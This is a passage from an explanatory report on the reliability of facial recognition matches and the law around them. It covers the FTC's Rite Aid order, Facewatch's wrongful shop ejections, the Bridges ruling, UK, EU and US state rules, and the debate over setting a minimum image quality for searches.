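The order's testing rule is stricter than most of the tests in the earlier sections. NIST and the National Physical Laboratory mainly test the software, whereas Rite Aid would have to account for its own cameras and the employees who respond to alerts. Rite Aid may not use the system without sound scientific evidence that its results are likely to be accurate.

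The rule about two wrong results would have removed the Bronx picture early, because every outcome staff recorded for it was a "Bad Match". However, a monthly review could have been too slow for the picture that caused over 900 alerts in five days. The rule also works only if employees record outcomes, which they had mostly failed to do.

The order sets no maximum error rate or minimum face size, so a lot would depend on how Rite Aid designed its tests. For example, if the software wrongly flagged one customer in 10,000, a test with 1,000 innocent volunteers would have a 90% chance of recording no false alerts, in which case Rite Aid could learn nothing from it about differences between groups.

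Rite Aid would also have to give people on the watchlist written notice, with the reason for their entry, unless safety concerns prevented it. It would have to notify anyone against whom it took potentially harmful action because of an alert. It would have to acknowledge a complaint within seven days, investigate it and reply within another 30 days. It could keep pictures for more than five years only with the customer's consent or if the law required it.

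The order binds only Rite Aid, which closed its last stores in October 2025, so these conditions may never apply to a working system. Winters (2024) treats the order as a warning to other businesses in *FTC’s Strong Rite Aid Enforcement Order Is a Warning to Companies*, an analysis for the privacy group EPIC.

### Facewatch in British shops

Facewatch, a British company, runs a much larger system of the same kind. More than 125 retailers with thousands of stores use it, and it sent them nearly 300,000 alerts in the first half of 2026, according to Biometric Update's *Facewatch retail facial recognition to notify police of repeat offender matches*. Facewatch's *Our Commitment to Personal Privacy* explains that the cameras compare everyone who enters with a watchlist that Facewatch holds, and that the person who receives an alert decides whether the match is right.

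Facewatch and the supermarket chain Sainsbury's both put the system's accuracy at 99.98%, according to GB News' *Sainsbury's shopper wrongly kicked out of store*. Facewatch (2023) gave a figure of 99.87% in live conditions. Neither claim specifies what the percentage is a share of, and the meaning of the figures depends on it.

If 99.98% of alerts are correct, about 60 of the 300,000 were wrong. If the figure instead means that the system handles 99.98% of shoppers correctly, it could wrongly flag one shopper in 5,000, which is 60 times the Metropolitan Police's rate per face. Thousands of stores might plausibly have a million shoppers a day, though this number is invented. With that many shoppers, there would be 200 wrong alerts a day and about 36,000 over half a year, or 12% of the 300,000 alerts.

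Neither calculation covers an innocent person whom staff have put on the watchlist by mistake. When the camera recognises that person, the match is technically correct. Byron Long was falsely accused at the discount chain B&M in 2025 after an earlier visit when he had bought £7 worth of goods, including cat treats. Biometric Update's *Human error blamed for false accusation at retailer using facial recognition* reports that Facewatch and B&M blamed human error. Long cleared his name with the shop's video, which staff told him was due to be deleted three days later.

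A security guard who had worked at a shop using Facewatch alleged that shops had also added innocent people to watchlists for malicious reasons, according to Big Brother Watch's *Innocent people are being wrongly placed on facial recognition watchlists* (2026). The campaign group had heard from 21 innocent people flagged in shops over the previous year. That is a minimum, because it counts only those who contacted the group.

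Staff can also challenge the wrong shopper after a correct alert. In January 2026 employees at a Sainsbury's in south London removed Warren Rajah, who had shopped there for a decade. Sainsbury's said it was a case of "the wrong person being approached in store". He had to send Facewatch a photograph and a copy of his passport to clear his name, according to Eastern Eye's *Sainsbury's wrongly ejects shopper over facial recognition error*.

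Something similar happened on 6 August at Sainsbury's East Dulwich store, where managers told Matt Arnold to leave after he had scanned his shopping and loyalty card. Facewatch told Asian Trader that its technology was "not at fault". According to Retail Customer Experience's *UK supermarket pauses facial recognition system after customer wrongly accused* (2026), Sainsbury's blamed employees for mishandling a valid alert and repeated that the system was 99.98% accurate and that a trained manager reviewed every match. It apologised and suspended the system at that store.

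The companies may well be right that the software worked in these British cases, but the public cannot check their explanations without the pictures and scores. A shopper is thrown out whether the software or the staff made the mistake, so an accuracy figure that leaves out staff mistakes understates the risk. The FTC's order deals with this better, because it would require Rite Aid to investigate both the match and the employee's response.

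Sainsbury's is nevertheless expanding its use of Facewatch face recognition from more than 55 stores to about 200 by Christmas 2026. It reports that over 90% of identified offenders do not come back, according to Biometric Update's *Sainsbury’s triples Facewatch facial recognition deployment across UK stores*. The system may deter offenders, which would help shop workers, who face serious abuse. But if Sainsbury's measures returns by alerts, it would also count offenders the cameras miss as having stayed away.

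Facewatch also plans to alert the police automatically, within four seconds, when the most serious offenders enter a shop. If those four seconds include a human review, the reviewer will have less time than participants took in the experiment by Merino and colleagues, and those participants were often wrong about small faces. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, has pointed out that the government's planned legal framework covers police use of face recognition but leaves out private companies.

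## What the law requires of a match

The FTC's order binds one company, and that company has no shops left. General laws on face recognition reach much further, though most are vaguer about pictures than the order was. Four questions bring out the differences between them:

- Must anyone check the quality of the image?
- Must anyone test the system for unequal errors between groups?
- Must a person confirm the result?
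- May police stop or arrest someone on a match alone?

### Bridges and the duty to look for bias

Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, came near South Wales Police's live facial recognition cameras twice, in a Cardiff shopping street in December 2017 and outside a defence exhibition in March 2018. He was not on a watchlist. He argued that scanning his face broke privacy, data protection and equality law. He lost in 2019, but in August 2020 the Court of Appeal upheld three of his five grounds of appeal in *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police*.

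The judges found that officers had too much freedom to choose where to put the cameras and whom to put on the list. This meant that the force's data protection assessment was deficient, as it wrongly assumed that nobody's right to private life had been infringed. The judges did not think the scanning itself was disproportionate, since the possible benefits were great and the effect on Bridges was minor. The police could therefore continue once they had better rules.

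The third successful ground matters most for the reliability of matches. Under section 149 of the Equality Act 2010, public bodies must have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination. The lower court concluded that the police had done enough because it had seen no evidence that this software was biased. The full judgment, *R (Bridges) v CC South Wales & ors* (2020), rejects that reasoning because the duty is meant to make public bodies find out what they do not yet know.

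South Wales Police argued, among other things, that officers checked every alert before acting. The judges replied that people also make mistakes, especially when identifying strangers, and that checking alerts does not show whether a force's software is biased.

Another answer was an officer's analysis of 290 alerts from deployments between June 2017 and June 2018.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
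| Alerts | 188 | 102 |
| Correct | 64 | 18 |
| Wrong | 124 | 84 |
| Wrong share of alerts | 66% | 82% |

The officer saw no bias in these figures, partly because two women on the watchlist with unusually common-looking faces had caused many of the wrong alerts. The judges objected that nobody knew the sex or race of everyone who had passed the cameras. Without that information, the 290 alerts can't show whether women or men faced a higher risk of a false alert. If half the crowd were women, a woman's risk was about a third lower than a man's, even though alerts for women were more often wrong. If women made up less than 40% of the crowd, a woman's risk was higher than a man's.

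The figures on race have the same gap. Of the people wrongly flagged, the officer classed 98.5% as white, but the share among those correctly flagged was 98%, which suggests that nearly everyone on the watchlist was white. The software had few chances to confuse a Black passer-by with a Black suspect, so the figures are of little use for estimating how often it would.

The force also relied on the software's maker. An executive from the NEC group said that the training pictures contained roughly equal numbers of men and women and a wide range of ethnicities, but would not release the details, for commercial reasons. The judges accepted that this refusal might be understandable, but held that the police could not pass their own duty on to a supplier and that calling the project a trial did not excuse them.

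Maxwell and Tomlinson (2020), in *Proving algorithmic discrimination in government decision-making*, see the Bridges ruling as making the police force responsible for testing its software for bias. People whose faces a camera has scanned cannot prove bias themselves because they have no access to the software. Maxwell and Tomlinson compare Bridges with a Canadian ruling on tests used to assess prisoners and a Dutch ruling on software for detecting benefit fraud. In both cases, judges also put the burden on the government. They leave open how much a public body must do when nobody has yet found bias in a particular kind of system.

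Bridges requires police to take reasonable steps to find out whether their software is biased, but it does not require the software to be unbiased. The court noted that there was no clear evidence of bias in the software it considered. A force that commissions a proper test, reads the result and keeps using the software for good reasons may well comply. The only remedy the judges granted was a declaration that the police had acted unlawfully. Law Gazette reported that Liberty's solicitor wanted the technology banned, while the chief constable was pleased that the court had seen no evidence of bias and said he had already commissioned academic analysis.

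The reasoning also applies to searches with saved images, because the equality duty covers everything a police force does. The software now in the Police National Database went live in November 2021, more than a year after the ruling, but the Home Office did not commission the laboratory's test until winter 2023. The ruling does not mention picture quality, so a test on clear portraits could satisfy a court even if the police mostly search with blurred stills.

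### The British plan for a statute

No British statute deals specifically with police face recognition. Forces rely on their general powers, which human rights, data protection and equality law restrict. To make an arrest, an officer must have reasonable grounds for suspicion and believe that the arrest is necessary. No statute prevents a match from counting as reasonable grounds, although police policy treats a match as intelligence only.

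In November 2026 the Home Office announced that it would legislate. The table separates the rules that bind the police today from those the government has proposed.

| | Law now | Government's plan |
|---|---|---|
| Basis | General police powers | A specific statute |
| Where live cameras may go | Each force's policy, which must limit officers' discretion | "Intelligence led and proportionate" use, with a national code |
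| Bias | Reasonable steps to find out | Independent tests for bias by age, gender and race |
| Enforcement | Several regulators, and people who sue | One body, which can seek an injunction |
| Shops | Data protection law | A separate code |

The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) says the statute would also cover other public bodies, and that the new body would take over the work of existing watchdogs. EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026) reports that the plan is to be part of a Police Reform Bill for England and Wales. Police Scotland would therefore remain outside the law while searching the same national database.

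The government had not yet put the bill before Parliament on 17 November, when William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the plan in *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026). The new body would presumably replace his office. He asked who would decide whether a system works well enough, what would count as proportionate, how anyone would enforce the shops' code and whether the new body would have enough money.

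Two of the proposals look weak. The first would let police use live cameras only when they believe that wanted people could be in the area. London police usually use a list of 15,000 people, so that is true of almost any busy street. The second would require software to be independently tested, but the software in the Police National Database already has been. The laboratory tested it on images with about 200 pixels between the eyes, so unless the statute or the code requires tests on typical police images, the main gap in the evidence could remain.

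Civil liberties groups disagree about how far the law should go. Big Brother Watch's *Response to Home Office Consultation on Police Use of FRT* (2026) objects that the technology spread through police forces and private companies without specific legislation. Statewatch's *Submission to Home Office consultation on a new legal framework* argues for prohibiting it in most cases. Computer Weekly's *Civil society* (2026) reports that in June a group of digital rights organisations sent the Home Office what they considered the minimum necessary protections. TechRadar's *UK policing minister promises new facial recognition camera laws* reports that privacy groups called the cameras "an indiscriminate tool" after the minister, Sarah Jones, announced the planned laws. Jones replied that the public broadly supports live cameras and that the new law would set limits. She said she would not expect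 police to use the cameras to find someone with an unpaid parking fine.

PROBabLE Futures' *Government consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use* (2026) suggests a stricter design, modelled on Britain's law on interception and other covert surveillance. Using the technology would be an offence unless the legal conditions were met. An officer who uploaded a picture for no good reason could then be prosecuted, whereas now they risk little more than discipline.

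Police leaders have mostly supported legislation, because unclear law also makes forces hesitate. The Independent Reviewer of Terrorism and State Threat Legislation agreed in *Response to Biometrics Consultation 2025/6* (2026) that the present rules give neither the police nor the public enough confidence. But the police have resisted a stricter match threshold that reduced their number of leads. Neil Basu, a former head of counter-terrorism policing, expects live cameras to catch many more criminals, provided there are safeguards and an officer makes the final decision. The judges in *Bridges* were less reassured by having an officer make the final decision.

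In its *Information Commissioner's response to Home Office Consultation on a new legal framework* (2026), the ICO supports responsible police use of face recognition but wants data protection law to stay central, partly because that law already applies, whereas a bill would not until enacted. The High Court left the present arrangements in place in April, when it upheld the Metropolitan Police's policy in Shaun Thompson's case. The claimants did not rely on the equality duty.

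### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is stricter than British law about live cameras. It prohibits police from identifying people in public places in real time, with three exceptions:

- searching for particular victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing people;
- preventing a specific and imminent threat to life, or a real threat of a terrorist attack;
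- finding a suspect in one of a list of serious crimes, such as murder, rape and armed robbery, that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years.

Even then, a country must first pass its own law allowing it. A judge or an independent authority must approve each use. In an emergency, police may start without approval, but they must request it within 24 hours. If the judge or authority refuses, police must stop at once and delete the data. Police may use the system only to confirm the identity of the person they are looking for. A London-style deployment, with thousands of people on the watchlist, many of them wanted for lesser offences, would not qualify.

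The rules are lighter for searches with saved images. Police looking for a suspect or a convicted person need approval from a judicial or administrative authority within 48 hours. They don't need it when first trying to identify a possible suspect from facts directly linked to the crime, such as a still from a burglary. The Act bans untargeted searches with no link to a crime, a threat or a missing person. It also bars police from making a decision that has harmful legal consequences for someone based only on the software's output.

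The best-known safeguard, in Article 14, is that nobody may act on an identification until at least two people with the right training and authority have separately verified it. EU or national lawmakers can exempt police, border and asylum authorities by law if they consider the rule disproportionate. This exemption does not cover shops or stadiums, so the rule could end up stricter for them than for the police.

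How much protection two reviewers give depends on the image. In the experiment by Merino and colleagues, untrained people accepted at least 20% of lookalike pairs with 10 pixels between the eyes. At a 20% error rate, two reviewers who made their mistakes independently would both accept a given lookalike 4% of the time. But a resemblance that misleads one reviewer will often mislead the other, so the real figure would lie between 4% and 20%. Requiring two people to agree also means rejecting more correct matches. The same people accepted only 44% of the true pairs, so two of them deciding independently would both accept about 19%.

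The ban on live identification has applied since February 2025. The rules for high-risk systems, which include face searches, were due to apply in August 2026, but an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027 (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) dates that law to 27 July. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* lists the postponed parts as sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, which include the two-person rule and the limits on later searches.

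For another year, the AI Act restricts face recognition on live cameras but has almost no rules for the searches that have led to most known wrongful arrests. A 2016 EU directive on police data fills part of the gap. It allows police to process biometric data only where strictly necessary, and generally forbids software from making harmful decisions on its own.

From December 2027, makers of these systems will also have to examine their data for bias and state how accurate each system is and what could reduce its accuracy. The system will have to log each search, the picture that led to any match and the names of the people who verified the match. Such logs would have settled several of the disputes in the American cases.

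### American states

The United States has no federal statute on police face recognition. Jake Laperruque of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, counted fifteen states with limits on police use at the start of 2025, and the number may be higher now. The fifteen did not include Michigan, North Dakota or Florida, whose police sought the warrants for Robert Williams, Angela Lipps and Robert Dillon respectively.

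The most common rule is that a match may not be the only basis for an arrest. Washington State's 2020 law forbids police from using a result as the "sole basis" for probable cause, and Alabama and Colorado have similar rules. Such a rule would probably not have prevented the arrests of Williams or Dillon, because in both cases the police also had a witness who had picked the man from a line-up. A line-up built around the software's suggestion counts as a second piece of evidence, even though it mostly repeats the first.

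Under Maryland's 2024 law, a match can support probable cause only together with additional evidence that police obtained independently. Police may run searches only for listed serious crimes, and they must tell the defence which systems and databases they searched. A court could still decide that a line-up based on the match is independent evidence, but the wording gives a defence lawyer a good argument that it isn't. The two known mistaken arrests in Maryland, of Kimberlee Williams and Alonzo Sawyer, happened before the law.

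Virginia went further in 2022 by barring matches from applications for search and arrest warrants, while letting defendants use them to show innocence. The rule stops an officer from presenting a "93% match" to a judge, but it may also hide where the suspicion came from. Under this rule, the warrant application in Dillon's case would have said that the restaurant manager picked him from the line-up, but not that a computer had chosen him first. Virginia requires police to keep records that would let the defence find this out, but they help only defendants whose lawyers ask for them.

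Washington also requires police to disclose a search to the defendant in good time before trial. Its rules on the probe image are unusually specific. Police may not search with a sketch or other hand-made image, or substantially alter a picture in ways the software's maker did not intend. Pasting in lips and eyes, as police did in New York, would probably break the rule on alterations. Staffordshire's composites would break the ban on hand-made images if a court treated a computer-made face as one.

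### What Francisco Arteaga was allowed to see

New Jersey's main contribution to the law came from a court case over a shop robbery in West New York in November 2019. Detectives sent a still from the shop's video to a state intelligence centre, where an analyst found no match and offered to search again with a better picture. The detectives instead sent the footage to the New York Police Department, where an officer took another still and ran a search that returned Francisco Arteaga as a possible match. Witnesses then picked him from sets of photographs.

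Arteaga's lawyers asked for the details of the search. Prosecutors argued that the software had only produced a lead, that the witnesses were the real evidence, and that the material belonged to another state's police. The trial judge refused the request. In June 2023 the appeal court reversed that decision in *State v. Arteaga*, because the defence could use the material to question how the police had arrived at him. The list included:

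- the original probe, and every edited copy with the changes made;
- the complete candidate list, in order, with scores or ranks;
- the software's name, source code and error rates;
- the analyst's report and qualifications.

The probe and the candidate list are probably the most useful items. An expert can use the original picture to count the pixels between the eyes and see what an officer added. The list can show a jury whether another man scored almost as high. Source code would be much less useful to the defence, because a neural network's behaviour depends on its training and is best seen in tests.

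As in Bridges, the court did not let the authorities use secrecy as an excuse. The ruling binds only New Jersey courts, and it helps only defendants who know that a search took place. It does not help someone who is held overnight before prosecutors drop the case.

### Does any of these laws set a minimum for the image?

None of them sets a measurable minimum for the probe. The table gives each regime's answer to the four questions.

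| | Image quality | Unequal errors | Human confirmation | Match alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK now | No statutory rule | Police must take reasonable steps to find out | Mainly police policy | Not specifically barred |
| EU, from December 2027 | Users must follow the maker's instructions | Makers must examine data for bias | Two people, with exceptions for police | Barred as the only basis for a harmful decision |
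| Washington State | Maker's guidance; no sketches | Independent tests possible; maker must fix unfair differences | Required for decisions with serious effects | Barred as the sole basis for probable cause |
| Virginia | No rule on the probe | NIST results must show "minimal" variation | A second examiner, under state model policy | Barred from warrant applications |

Virginia requires face recognition software to have found at least 98% of the right people in a NIST test on "datasets relevant to the application". The best programs miss about 0.07% on mugshots and would pass. On NIST's airport concourse test, the best program of 2024 missed 5% and would fail. Whether a program passes therefore depends on which datasets count as relevant, and a vendor will naturally point to the mugshots. The law also sets no limit on false matches, so a program can reach a higher hit rate by lowering its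 match threshold and producing more of them.

The EU and Washington State could end up with a minimum image quality indirectly. If a maker's instructions said that a face needs, say, 40 pixels between the eyes, the law would oblige users to follow them. But the maker chooses the number, and could set it low to sell to more customers or very high so that every error becomes the customer's fault. Detroit's settlement requires examiners to refuse an "unsuitable" image, and the FTC's order required Rite Aid to write its own standards, but neither gives a figure.

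### The case for a minimum

A numerical limit on image quality, such as a minimum distance between the pupils, is easy to check. An examiner can measure the distance before a search, and an auditor or a defence expert can measure it again years later. Whether an image is "suitable" depends on judgement, and the analysts studied by Bacci and colleagues often failed to recognise a useless picture.

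A minimum image quality would also make the rules on human confirmation more meaningful. Most of these laws rely on a person to catch the software's mistakes, but at 10 pixels people do little better than guess. Without a minimum, the law can require a check that no reviewer is able to do.

The idea has some support among researchers. Oswald, Jorgensen and colleagues, writing about the Thompson case, call for stricter scrutiny of thresholds and image quality, including tests in real-world conditions. They ask for standards and evaluation procedures rather than a particular number of pixels.

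### The case against a minimum

There is no obvious minimum image quality to set in law. In the experiment by Merino and colleagues, people's accuracy fell gradually as the faces shrank, and the software still worked at a size where people were close to guessing. NIST found that the best recent programs work well on images from luggage-rack cameras, which most programs failed on a decade ago. A minimum written into a statute in 2027 might be badly out of date by 2035.

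The cost could also be high. A camera that records images 1,920 pixels wide captures about 121 pixels between the eyes when its view is one metre across, and proportionally fewer as the view widens.

| Minimum between the eyes | Widest view that meets it |
|---|---|
| 20 pixels | 6 metres |
| 50 pixels | 2.4 metres |
| 64 pixels, the low end of US forensic guidance | 1.9 metres |

A 64-pixel minimum would stop police from searching with most footage from ordinary shop and street cameras, including footage of murders, even though some of those searches would have found the right person.

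A legal minimum pixel count would miss many of the faults that caused trouble in real cases. The card portrait that led police to Angela Lipps and the photographs of Woody Harrelson would probably have passed. A sharp picture of someone in dark glasses also has plenty of pixels, and officers might trust it more because it had met a legal standard. Enhancement programs can enlarge a tiny face to any size, so the rule would have to apply to the original recording. One poor frame may also fail the minimum even when the whole clip contains enough information to identify someone.

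These objections are strong against a statute that bans searches below a single minimum face size, but weaker against a minimum that only limits what police may do with the result. Below that minimum, police could still search and look for other evidence, but a reviewer's agreement would not count as confirmation, and officers could not put the person into a line-up or mention the match in a warrant application without disclosing the size of the face. Detectives could still confirm a real lead with phone records, purchases or an alibi check. A regulator could set the minimum for each program after testing it on camera images, and revise it when the software changes.

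Britain could adopt such a rule most easily, because the government still has to write its code of practice, in consultation with the new oversight body. A figure in the code would be much easier to update than one in an Act of Parliament. In its announcement, the Home Office promised tests for bias but did not mention image quality.
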